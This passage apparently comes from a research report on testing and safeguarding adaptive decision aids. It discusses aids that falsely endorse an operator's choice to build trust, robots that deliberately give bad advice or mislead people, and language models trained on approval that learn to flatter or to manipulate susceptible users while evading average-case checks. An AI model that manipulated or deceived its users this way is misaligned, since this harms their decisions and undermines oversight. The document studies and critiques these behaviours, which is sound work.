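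Public track records help less if some lies go undetected. In Arcaklioglu and Eksin's model, a seller who misdescribes half of all defective phones, and whose buyers detect half of those lies, gets an honesty score of about 67% instead of 50%. An aid's record would look too good for the same reason if operators seldom learned how the options they rejected would have turned out.

An operator's threat to ignore an aid permanently after one bad suggestion is undermined by renegotiation when the aid is the only source of information, because both sides would gain from starting afresh after a lapse. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025) proves that, if the arrangement has to survive renegotiation, the person receiving advice always falls short of the best result that endless repetition could otherwise support. Outside checks on the aid's scores do not require the operator to carry out a threat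 that would hurt both sides.

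## Testing whether the aid improves decisions

An aid that sometimes suggests an option it rates as worse has a certain cost and an uncertain benefit. Before anyone depends on such an adaptive aid, its designer should compare it with three simpler conditions:

| Condition | What the comparison can establish |
|---|---|
| No aid | Whether the adaptive aid helps at all |
| Always-best aid | Whether adapting to the operator improves on plain good advice |
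| Always-matching aid | Whether high agreement and reliance go with better choices |

The test should include a no-aid condition because even good advice can do harm. *Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users* (Dieckow and Murena, 2026) demonstrates that an aid that only ever suggests the best actions for a task can leave a person worse off than no help would, as happened in the earlier five-state process. Operators in the no-aid condition should still enter an initial choice and then confirm or change it. Otherwise, an apparent benefit of the aid could come from taking a second look at the problem.

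In a simulation, the designer can run every simulated operator through all the conditions with the same random draws. With people, it is safer to assign each person to one condition at random, because reliance carries over. Someone who has spent an hour with an always-matching aid may keep trusting the next aid for a while. If there are too few operators for separate groups, as there may be with search-and-rescue professionals, the designer can randomise the order of the conditions and give most weight to the results from each person's first condition.

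A further condition can check the timing by giving one group as many matching suggestions as the adaptive aid would give, but at random moments. If this group does equally well, the aid's estimates of reliance add nothing. *Improving Human Sequential Decision-Making with Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a similar check on the content of advice. The comparison conditions included the tip that earlier participants had suggested most often, and a tip about the action on which people most often differed from the best policy. Almost any sensible tip might beat no tip, so comparing the learning algorithm's tip with other tips is a better test of the algorithm.

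Ideally, the conditions differ in only one respect. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), an aid gives financial advice on either all eight tasks or only six. The advice is always correct, so any difference in acceptance cannot come from one group receiving more accurate advice. Researchers testing matching cannot keep the quality of advice equal, because some matching suggestions are deliberately worse, so they have to report both the quality of the suggestions and how operators respond to them.

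### The published simulations

Heintzman and Williams compared their aid with an always-best aid, using simulated operators who each played 30 games of 25 trials. They tried three values each for the reliance threshold, the agreement effect b₂ and the parameter s, which makes 27 combinations. Their aid produced higher mean reliance in all of them:

| Threshold | Smallest gain | Average gain | Largest gain |
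|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2% | 5.9% | 7.8% |
| 0.6 | 7.0% | 9.4% | 11.6% |
| 0.7 | 8.0% | 18.6% | 28.3% |

The gains were largest for the most reluctant operators, those with a threshold of 0.7. Heintzman and Williams regard gains of 5% or less as negligible, and three combinations, all at the lowest threshold, had gains that small.

These figures measure mean reliance, although the aid's stated goal is total reward. The two can differ completely. Take the earlier simplified calculation, with an operator who relies on the aid once belief reaches 0.75. The long-run results are:

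| Aid | Trials on which the operator relies on it | Choices improved minus choices made worse |
|---|---|---|
| Always-best | 0 | 0 |
| Always-matching | 100% | 0 |
| Match-or-optimise rule | 67% | 33% |

The always-matching aid would rank first in a comparison based on reliance, even though it does not improve decisions. When it mispredicts the operator's choice, it sometimes causes the operator to switch, but these switches make the decision worse as often as they make it better.

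Heintzman and Williams also report a measure they call performance, which has a similar weakness. A trial counts as a success if the aid correctly predicts whether the operator will rely on it and, when the operator does not, also matches the operator's choice. An aid that perfectly predicted an operator who never relied on it would score 100% without changing any decisions.

The gains at high thresholds may look larger partly because of how they are calculated. Heintzman and Williams describe the figures as percentage differences between the two aids' mean reliance. If these are relative differences, a rise from 20% to 25.6% of trials and a rise from 70% to 89.6% are both gains of 28%. Reluctant operators rely on any aid less often, so the same number of extra trials produces a larger percentage gain for them.

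The gains also do not grow with the strength of the agreement effect, b₂, even though the aid works by agreeing. Averaged over the other settings, they are 11.0% when b₂ is 0.01, 12.3% when it is 0.03 and 10.6% when it is 0.05. A stronger agreement effect also makes each failed attempt to match more harmful, which may cancel the benefit. Some of the variation may be chance, since the published comparison has no margins of error and Heintzman and Williams attribute one irregularity to too few trials.

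A deeper problem is that the simulated operators obey the same equations as the aid's model of them, though the parameters may differ. The simulations therefore test only whether the aid can steer operators whose behavior fits those equations.

A harder test would use operators who follow other rules, such as accepting a fixed share of suggestions. Suppose an operator picks A on half of the trials and follows half of all suggestions whatever the aid does. An aid that always suggests the best option adds 0.0125 points per trial. An aid that tries to match the operator on a third of the trials, predicting the operator's choice with 80% accuracy, adds only 0.0083. It loses a third of the benefit, and matching doesn't make this operator follow more suggestions. A designer should know the size of this loss before relying on an agreement effect.

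*When not to help* (2025) reports a simulation with the same circularity, but it includes a no-aid condition and uses a better outcome measure, the share of decisions that were right. Over 100 decisions, simulated people chose correctly 77% of the time without advice, 85% with constant advice and 91% with an aid that planned when to speak. The planning aid stayed silent in familiar situations, whereas constant advice gradually made the simulated people less engaged and less likely to follow advice in difficult situations. The results show how much planning would improve decisions if people behaved as the equations assume.

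The paper by Heintzman and Williams also describes its comparison inconsistently. Its abstract describes the rival "myopic" aid as one that suggests only the operator's predicted choice, which would be an always-matching aid, but the body defines it as an always-best aid. The body's definition is probably correct, because it introduces the results and because an always-matching aid would normally be hard to beat on mean reliance under these equations.

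### Why payoffs are a poor measure

Comparing the rewards that operators earn would address this, but in the two gambles it would take a very large experiment. Suppose operators pick A half of the time without help, and the aid switches their choice from A to B on a third of trials. That is a large effect on behaviour, but it raises the average reward by only 0.05/3, or about 0.017 points per trial, while the reward on a single trial has a standard deviation of about 1.46 points.

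The usual formula for the number of trials needed in each of two equal groups is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation)² / (gain)².

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gain. Here n comes to roughly 120,000 independent trials per group. At 750 trials each, that is 160 operators per group. With 50 operators per group, the experiment would miss the gain about two times in three. (B's payoffs vary more than A's, so the aided group is slightly noisier than assumed and the true requirement is nearer 128,000.)

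If the interface records the initial choice and both payoffs, the designer can compare the payoff from the final choice with the payoff the initial choice would have given. This reduces the number of trials needed to about 40,000 in a single group, which is still a lot. The comparison also misses any effect of the aid on the initial choices.

Scoring each choice by its expected value works much better than scoring it by its payoff. Every choice of A then counts as 0.75 and every choice of B as 0.80, whatever the gamble paid. The average gain is unchanged, but chance no longer affects the score, so about 30 independent trials per group are enough. Choices by one person are not independent, since someone who likes A tends to keep choosing it. But even if each operator made the same final choice on every trial, about 30 operators per group would be enough. Testing an aid that improved only one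 choice in twenty would take about 1,600 independent trials with expected values and more than five million with payoffs.

This works only if someone knows the odds. The designer of the gambles knows them, but in a search the probabilities come from a model. If the aid uses the same model, an operator who accepts every suggestion gets a perfect score by definition. The evaluation of ADDAM had this flaw. The scores should come from an independent source, such as expert judgement or a simulator with true probabilities that the aid has no access to. Recording actual outcomes is still useful for checking whether the assumed odds are roughly right.

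### Trials with people

The earlier experiments on agreement measured how often people switched. None tested whether an aid that matches people's choices to gain influence earns more reward in the end. The nearest evidence comes from programs that learn from data how to support a person. In the trials below, the program chose what type of help to give, but not which option to suggest.

Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, asked people to choose the better of two sets of exercises for a fictitious person. A specialist in human movement had decided the right answers, so luck did not affect the scores. On each question the program could offer one of four types of help:

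- nothing
- an explanation without a recommendation
- a recommendation with an explanation
- a button that revealed both.

The researchers gave 142 people randomly varied types of help, then applied Q-learning to the records without experimenting on more users. The program used the person's past answers, the concept behind the question, and the person's "need for cognition", or how much they enjoy demanding thought. One version was designed to produce correct answers on the current question, and another to produce correct answers later, without help.

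In the first experiment, 316 people answered 21 questions with support from an AI that was wrong on six of them. Participants who enjoy demanding thought answered 75% of questions correctly when their help was chosen for accuracy, compared with 67% when they always received a recommendation and explanation. The other participants answered 70% and 65% correctly, respectively. Both differences were statistically significant.

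A later version of the paper, *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gives fuller results for the second experiment, which had 964 participants and six conditions. The AI alone was right on 73% of the questions. The first figure in each cell is for people with a high need for cognition and the second for those with a low one:

| How the program chose the help | Correct with help | Correct afterwards, without help |
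|---|---|---|
| Learned, for accuracy | 75% / 77% | 63% / 62% |
| Learned, for accuracy and skill | 72% / 73% | 64% / 62% |
| Learned, for skill | 67% / 68% | 60% / 62% |
| At random | 68% / 68% | 65% / 62% |
| Always an explanation only | 69% / 70% | 62% / 66% |
| Always a recommendation and explanation | 69% / 67% | 63% / 58% |

The program that learned to maximise accuracy again beat every fixed or random type of help on the current questions. However, the researchers gave it information that no real aid would have, namely whether the AI's recommendation was right. It often showed nothing when the recommendation was wrong, while people in the fixed conditions saw the bad advice. Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge that giving the program this information is unrealistic.

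Neither experiment included a simple condition that gave everyone the recommendation when it was right and nothing when it was wrong, without adapting to the person. This could have shown how much the learning contributed. The types of help the program learned to use for accuracy did not differ significantly between people with high and low need for cognition, so adapting to that trait may have added little.

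The accuracy program also used a discount factor of zero, so it ignored future trials. Its success is therefore not evidence for giving up reward now to gain influence later.

The results for skill were mostly null. In the first experiment, people with a low need for cognition got 66% of the later questions right after help chosen to build skill, compared with 56% after help chosen for accuracy. The second experiment, which was larger and had more test questions, showed no such difference. Help chosen to build skill did not significantly improve later performance over constant recommendations in either experiment. In the first, however, the plausible range for people with a low need for cognition ran from 0.34 standard deviations worse to 0.48 better, so a moderate effect is still possible.

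Neither experiment included a group that practised without any aid, so they can compare the effects of different kinds of help on skill, but they cannot show whether people would have learned more on their own.

In 2026, Harvard's engineering school (SEAS) publicised a study of adaptive AI advice with more than 1,000 participants. The announcement describes the same exercise task and two experiments, with 316 and 964 people, so it should not count as a separate replication.

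In *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies* (2025), Bhatt, Chen and colleagues tested Modiste, a program that learns about each person from scratch. After every answer, it updates its estimate of how often that person makes mistakes on similar questions with each type of help. It then usually picks the type with the lowest estimated error, but sometimes tries others.

In one task, 30 people identified animals in 100 images. They received either no help, a model's prediction or a summary of other people's answers. The researchers had corrupted some images so that each source of help was reliable for only some animals. The better of two versions of Modiste led to fewer errors than every alternative, including a policy learned from other people. This is a fair demonstration that the method can find a pattern, but the researchers had designed the task to require such a method.

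In the other task, 50 people answered 60 questions on mathematics, biology, computer science and US foreign policy, with or without answers from an early OpenAI language model. Modiste improved results over giving no help, but not over always showing the model's answer. In earlier simulations of people whose best type of help varied by topic, personalised support reduced avoidable errors from 12 percentage points to 5. But most of the real participants did better with the model's answers, which left little to personalise.

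Both results are based on few decisions. The researchers scored only each person's last ten trials, and each condition had five people in the image task and ten in the question task, which gives 50 and 100 decisions per condition. Even with 100, a real difference of ten percentage points could easily go unnoticed. Scoring only the last trials also leaves out the mistakes people made while the program was learning. If an aid gives worse suggestions early to be more persuasive later, this would leave out most of the mistakes it causes.

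*Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) evaluates another learned policy for deciding when to show decision support, and finds that the policy helps more when people follow the advice. To analyze adherence, it compares how often people's answers agree with the AI's advice when they have and haven't seen it. This comparison is a practical way to separate influence from coincidental agreement when a study doesn't record people's initial choices.

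Results from aids that restrict a person's choices do not transfer to aids that can only make suggestions. For example, the system in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2026) limits which actions the person can choose. An aid with the same knowledge of the task may achieve much less if it can only suggest actions.

### What a reviewer should ask for

The main result should be the expected reward of final choices over the whole horizon in each condition. The study should also report this reward for successive blocks of trials, because an aid that builds reliance first should do worse at the beginning and better later. If it never does better, building reliance first did not work.

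Acceptance rates don't measure whether an aid improves decisions. In the route-choice experiment, the advice drivers accepted most often did not save the most fuel. Trust ratings can be even more misleading. In the first exercise experiment, among people with a low need for cognition, those who trusted the AI more also made more mistakes on questions where it was wrong.

The next thing to ask for is a count of correct and incorrect switches. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of reliance on AI and found that eight reported how often people switched. That rate alone can conceal opposite results. Suppose two operators each disagree with an aid 100 times, and the aid is right in 60 of those cases:

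| | Operator X | Operator Y |
|---|---|---|
| Switches to the better option, out of 60 | 45 | 20 |
| Switches to the worse option, out of 40 | 5 | 30 |
| Switch rate | 50% | 50% |
| Net change in good choices | +40 | −10 |

Two measures in the review distinguish these cases. Relative AI reliance is how often an operator who starts with a wrong answer switches to the right one when the aid suggests it. It is 75% for X and 33% for Y. Relative self-reliance is how often an operator who starts with the right answer keeps it when the aid suggests a wrong one. It is 88% for X and 25% for Y.

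Neither measure is enough for an aid that uses matching suggestions, because both leave out cases in which the operator and the aid agree on the wrong option. Under the match-or-optimise rule, for example, the operator whose threshold is 0.75 would score 91% on relative AI reliance and 100% on relative self-reliance. Despite these high scores, the aid would falsely endorse the operator's choice on 13% of all trials. A reviewer should ask for the number of false endorsements separately.

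The last measure is how well people decide after the aid is removed. In Noti and colleagues' example of three medical tests, the aid that works around the doctor's misunderstanding does better on the first patient but worse on every later one. A short trial would favour this aid, even though it prevents learning. Only a longer trial or a test without the aid would reveal the problem.

Such a test should use new problems, before and after the period with the aid, and include the no-aid group so that improvement from practice is not counted as a benefit of the advice. It also needs enough questions. Buçinca and colleagues asked six questions after the aided period in their first experiment and nine in their second. If a person knows 60% of the answers, their score has a standard error of 20 percentage points with six questions and 16 with nine. Averaging over a large group can make up for this,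 but so few questions cannot show whether a particular operator has become worse at the job.

An aid for search and rescue also needs to be tested with people who run searches, over about as many decisions as they would make in a real search. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used people without relevant expertise, and seven used a simulated AI. They also note that few studies track how reliance develops over time.

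## Recognising and limiting manipulation

An aid that can only suggest is useful only if it influences the operator, so its designer needs to know which kinds of influence are acceptable. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways of changing what someone believes or does. Rational persuasion offers facts and reasons, and succeeds only if they hold up when the person thinks them over. Manipulation deliberately gets around the person's reasoning, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information. Deception, or deliberately causing a false belief, is one form of manipulation.

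Akbulut and colleagues also distinguish process harm from outcome harm. Manipulation always does process harm, because it undermines the person's ability to decide for themselves. It does outcome harm only if it works and leaves the person worse off. Much of the disagreement about matching suggestions is over which harm should count.

### The case for and against matching

The designers defend their approach by its outcomes. In a search for a lost person, the aid serves the operator's own goal. Heintzman and Williams also refuse to increase reliance on the aid by displaying an inflated figure for its capability. And if an operator would ignore an aid that always suggests the best option, one that sometimes agrees with the operator may lead to better final choices.

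This argument is most convincing when operators rate the aid lower than it deserves because it has disagreed with them. In the earlier calculation, operators who often chose badly came to underrate an aid that always suggested the best option, and an aid that sometimes agreed with them could correct that.

The objection is that the process misleads the operator. An operator who sees "choose A" will assume that the aid considers A the better option, when the aid may have ranked B first. The operator is then wrong about both A and the aid, because an aid that would have endorsed any choice doesn't show competence by endorsing this one. Heintzman and Williams write that the predictor lets the aid "take advantage of the agreement bias", which comes close to the definition of manipulation above.

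Matching can also push the operator's belief above the aid's true capability. In the earlier example of an aid with a capability of 0.70, matching brings a long-run gain only with operators whose threshold is above 0.70, so the whole gain depends on their overrating the aid. Heintzman and Williams report some "overshoot" in reliance when the agreement effect is strong.

If an operator overrates the aid, the extra trust remains when the advice gets worse, for example because the aid is working from an outdated map. A designer could argue that an operator with a threshold of 0.75 is too demanding, and that overrating the aid cancels this out. That may be true while the aid gives good advice.

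Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, list four things to look for. Applied to the match-or-optimise rule, they give a mixed result:

| Aspect | Question | Match-or-optimise rule |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Does influencing the person increase the system's reward? | Yes, if agreement builds reliance |
| Intent | Does the system behave as if it were planning that influence? | Depends on the program |
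| Covertness | Is the person unaware of the attempt? | Yes, unless someone explains the rule |
| Harm | Is the person worse off? | Depends on the comparison |

One way to test for intent is to remove the agreement effect from the aid's model of the operator and see whether its suggestions change. An aid that plans ahead would stop matching the operator, but Heintzman and Williams's aid would keep matching because its rule is fixed, so the plan is its designers'. Carroll and colleagues stress that designers remain responsible in both cases.

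On balance, a matching suggestion is manipulative if the operator reasonably takes it for a recommendation, the aid ranks another option higher, and the purpose is to gain influence. Higher rewards may excuse such a suggestion, but it is still not honest advice. A practical check is whether the suggestion would still work on an operator who knew the rule behind it.

### Misleading advice that nobody programmed

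Planning can also produce misleading advice even if no designer intends it. In the simulated search by Guo and colleagues, the robot had to limit injuries and lost time over 15 sites. The robot's plan assumed that people who didn't follow its advice would do the opposite, so when trust was low, its best option was to recommend the wrong action. Very low trust was then about as useful as very high trust, and quicker to reach because a failure affected trust twice as much as a success. When trust was near the midpoint, the robot deliberately gave bad advice to lower it.

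Guo and colleagues' remedy is a trust-seeking reward:

reward at site k = task reward + λ(k), if the recommendation raises trust

λ(k) = 80 / (1 + e^(0.5k))

The bonus λ(k) is worth about 30 points at the first site, 6 at the fifth and less than 0.1 at the last. For comparison, a wrong decision about protective gear loses 44 to 49 points. The table shows the average total reward for an accurate robot that expects people to do the opposite of what it suggests. Totals closer to zero are better.

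| Starting trust | What people really do when they don't follow | Task reward only | With the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | The opposite | −798 | −801 |
| 0.67 | Use their own judgement | −716 | −698 |
| 0.33 | The opposite | −768 | −833 |
| 0.33 | Use their own judgement | −809 | −763 |

The bonus causes almost no loss of points when people start out trusting the robot. When they start out distrustful and actually do the opposite of what it recommends, the bonus causes a loss of 65 points and raises average trust only from 0.33 to 0.35. The bonus also fades too early to prevent bad advice at the last site.

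The evidence on machine advice suggests that distrustful people use their own judgement. If so, a better remedy is to correct the robot's model of them to reflect this. A robot with that model never deliberately gave bad advice, and with a starting trust of 0.33 it scored −711 without any bonus.

The bonus would be risky in an aid like Heintzman and Williams's, because it rewards anything that raises trust. In Guo and colleagues' model, only correct recommendations raise trust. Where agreeing with the person also raises it, the bonus would reward false endorsements. A designer who adopts the bonus should tie it to correct recommendations rather than to trust.

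*Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (Losey and Sadigh, 2019) shows that misleading behaviour can emerge without reverse psychology. In its example, a person and a robot set a table in two rounds. Both want plates on the table, but each would rather the other carried them. The person doesn't know how hard carrying is for the robot and has to infer this from the robot's actions.

If the person knew the true cost, the robot would carry two plates in each round. But if the person trusts that the robot's actions simply reflect its costs, the robot does better to carry one plate and stop, because the person then concludes that carrying is hard for it and brings two plates in the second round.

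| | Plates on the table | Robot's score | Person's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person knows the robot's cost | 4 | 2.4 | 4 |
| Person trusts the robot | 3 | 2.8 | 2 |

The robot gains 0.4 points and the person loses 2. Suspicion protects the person only if they already have good reason to think carrying is easy for the robot. Even a fully rational person ends up carrying the plates if their expectations are vague.

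Misleading someone can also leave them better off. In another simulation, a robot and a person pushed a table towards a goal. The robot first pulled it the wrong way, so the person took over. Both did better than when the robot was straightforward.

Losey and Sadigh then tested the idea on ten volunteers, who balanced a simulated pole together with a robot. The robot unbalanced the pole at the start of the task to get them more involved. They did become more active, although the pole stayed upright less of the time. They also wrongly concluded that the robot did not want it upright. Yet they rated their understanding of the robot's goal at 5.05 out of 7, compared with 5.45 for a robot that simply helped, a difference that could be due to chance. Asking operators whether they understand an aid is therefore a poor way to detect manipulation. (Heintzman and Williams cite this paper as evidence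 that agreement sways people's opinions, but its experiment did not vary agreement.)

### Language models trained on approval

Developers train some chatbots partly on users' ratings, and people often give high ratings to answers that please them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered users excessively. The company later said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had contributed to the flattery. Williams, Carroll and colleagues, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on feedback from simulated users. The models learned to manipulate the few users who were susceptible and behaved normally with the rest, so a check on average behaviour could easily miss the manipulation.

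Agreement taken at face value can mislead even careful reasoners. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) models how a rational person responds to examples that an AI has selected to fit the person's hypothesis. The person becomes more certain without getting closer to the truth.

The same reasoning applies to endorsements. Suppose an operator thinks A and B are equally likely to be the better option and believes the aid is right 80% of the time. One endorsement of A should raise the operator's confidence in A to 80%, and a second, independent one should raise it to 94%. If the aid would have endorsed either option regardless of which was better, the operator's confidence should stay at 50%.

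Flattery can also make users more willing to return. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* found that people rated themselves 13% more likely to use a model again for similar questions if it had been sycophantic. A company that chose models by such ratings would therefore favour those that flatter users.

The effect on decisions is less clear. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, studied 1,500 people across 30 types of decision. The model flattered them and favoured considerations that supported their initial leanings, but its advice still made their decisions less polarised. Conlon and Schwardmann conclude that the information in the advice generally outweighed the sycophancy. Making the model more sycophantic weakened the benefit, and participants did not prefer the more sycophantic version. The difference from the previous result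 may reflect the subject matter, since people probably want validation more in a personal conflict than in an economic choice.

Akbulut and colleagues tested deliberate influence on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants either discussed a policy, an investment or a health supplement with a model that had a hidden goal, or read one-sided information cards. One version had instructions to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or guilt. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of its responses contained at least one such technique, compared with 8.8% for a version that had only the hidden goal. Both versions changed people's views on policy more than the cards did, with no detectable difference between the two. On investments and health, the manipulative version was more effective on some measures. Counting manipulative phrases is therefore an unreliable way to measure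 a model's influence.

That experiment shows what a model can do when instructed, but not what approval training produces. To find out whether a model that users like also helps them, researchers have to measure both. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) does this for four versions of a model, from objective to strongly sycophantic, by measuring users' opinions of each version and their results on everyday tasks.

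### Safeguards and their costs

The simplest safeguard is for the aid to suggest only the option it rates best. This rules out false endorsements, but operators who demand a lot of an aid may then ignore it. If the interface records the operator's initial choice, the aid can recover most of this loss by indicating when it actually agrees with that choice and sometimes making no suggestion, as in the earlier comparison.

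The aid could also show its prediction and label it as one: "You will probably choose A. B has the higher expected reward." The operator can then tell the forecast from the recommendation. The second sentence is needed because a forecast alone would still hide the aid's assessment of the options. The label may remove the agreement effect, and the forecast may strengthen the operator's habit. The experiments on agreement did not test such a label. The closest evidence comes from the three ADDAM students who followed recommendations they knew came from their own past behaviour.

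A third safeguard is to optimise each trial separately, so that the aid gains nothing by building reliance. In Oberman's example, the incentive appears once a session lasts sixteen rounds. A message that builds reliance lowers the advisor's approval by 0.1 points now, but it raises the share of advice the person follows by 0.01, which adds 0.01 points in every later round. With a discount factor of 0.95, these gains take 15 later rounds to make up for the loss. If the relationship never ended and reliance never faded, the advisor's best policy would be to build reliance for 64 rounds, until the person followed about 47% of its advice.

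Oberman's short sessions work because reliance returns to zero after each one. Wiping the software's memory would not reset reliance in an operator who uses the same aid every day and remembers it.

Optimising each trial separately works less well in a search, because sweeping one sector changes the odds for the others. A better version plans the search ahead but treats the operator's adherence as fixed, as Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's method does. Carroll and colleagues call this hiding an incentive, because the program plans as if its outputs could not change some aspect of the person. Hiding the incentive does not prevent all bad advice. A robot programmed to expect people to do the opposite of what it suggests can misadvise them even on a single trial, and a chatbot rewarded for approval can still earn more reward immediately by flattering the user.

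Designers can also forbid the aid from making matching suggestions whenever the operator's estimated belief has reached the aid's measured capability. This cap would let the aid correct undeserved distrust without creating undeserved trust. However, an aid with a capability of 0.70 could never get the operator with a threshold of 0.75 to rely on it. The aid also cannot observe belief, so the cap depends on the accuracy of the model used to estimate it.

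Oberman analyses a stricter cap, a fixed limit on the share of advice that the person follows. The cap limits the person's future losses, but it also restricts helpful influence and does not reverse earlier steering. The general guarantee is weak, because with a discount factor of 0.95 it is informative only if the cap is below 5%.

The last safeguard is a log. Checking suggestions one at a time does not reveal the problem, because a suggestion that matches the operator's choice changes nothing on that trial but, as Oberman points out, can still build reliance. The aid should therefore record its ranking of the options before it picks a suggestion, and store it with the initial choice, the suggestion and the final choice. Over 750 trials with the threshold-0.75 operator, a log of the match-or-optimise rule would show about 100 false endorsements and about 25 trials on which the aid suggested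 the worse option after the operator had picked the better one.

A log is easy to keep, but it reveals manipulation only after it has happened, and only if someone reads it. It is also a detailed record of the operator's mistakes, which an employer could misuse. Still, every aid that adapts to its operator should have one, because without it a reviewer cannot check whether the other safeguards work.

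### What EU law requires

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the objective or effect of distorting people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision, leads to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Akbulut and colleagues note that this defines manipulation mainly by its outcome, so it leaves out much of what they call process harm.

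Article 5 probably does not cover most matching suggestions. A false endorsement leaves the operator with the choice they had already made, and it is meant to improve the later decisions it influences. The case for applying Article 5 would be stronger if an aid built up trust and then steered a search away from the sector where the missing person was.

The word "purposefully" raises the question of whose purpose counts. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), written while the law was still a draft, argues that a system can have intent in the relevant sense without reasoning as a human does, if it shows a systematic pattern of behaviour that serves an objective. A log would be evidence of such a pattern if it showed that an aid endorses inferior options mainly when it predicts that the operator will reject better ones.

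Article 5 has applied since 2 February 2025. That month, the European Commission published guidelines that distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion, which is transparent and respects people's autonomy.

Article 14 requires designers of high-risk systems to make effective human oversight possible. The people overseeing a system must be able to interpret its output correctly, disregard or override it, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. High-risk uses include dispatching emergency responders and setting priorities among them, which could cover a search-and-rescue aid.

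Matching suggestions fit badly with Article 14, because the operator cannot tell them from real recommendations. An aid that gains influence because people overrate it also encourages the bias that the article warns about.

The Act, as adopted in 2024, applies Article 14 to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing this date, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as emergency dispatch. Designers can check the current consolidated text for the date that applies.

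### Why the final say is not enough

An operator who can override an aid does not necessarily control the result. In Xu and Dean's example, a loan manager makes every final decision, but an algorithm that can predict how the manager will respond can obtain the decision its designer wants each time. Xu and Dean warn of "accountability laundering", in which the designer gets the desired decisions while the person who made them takes the blame.

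The flood-defence experiment by Yazan and colleagues suggests how far people's decisions can move while they remain free to refuse. Among participants who had first approved the budget that experts recommended, 54% to 60% rejected it after talking to an assistant that argued against it. Only 9.5% of those who had first rejected it switched to approving it. Every group talked to an assistant, so we can't tell how many participants would have changed their minds without one. The budget decision also had no correct answer, so the result shows influence but not harm.

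A better measure of control is how much the outcome depends on what the aid suggests. Suppose an operator would choose A on 60% of trials without help and has an adherence level of 80%. The operator chooses B 88% of the time if the aid suggests B, but only 8% of the time if it suggests A. The operator can refuse on every trial, but the aid's suggestion largely determines the result. This may be harmless while the aid gives good advice. Oberman therefore defines a person's power by what they could still secure whatever the advisor said.

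Designers can measure this in training exercises, where mistakes do no damage, by including some suggestions that experts know to be bad and counting how many the operators reject. The operators should agree to this beforehand and see the results afterwards. They also need regular practice without the aid, because unassisted skill can decline with disuse. Oberman points out that neither a cap on influence nor a memory reset would restore that skill.
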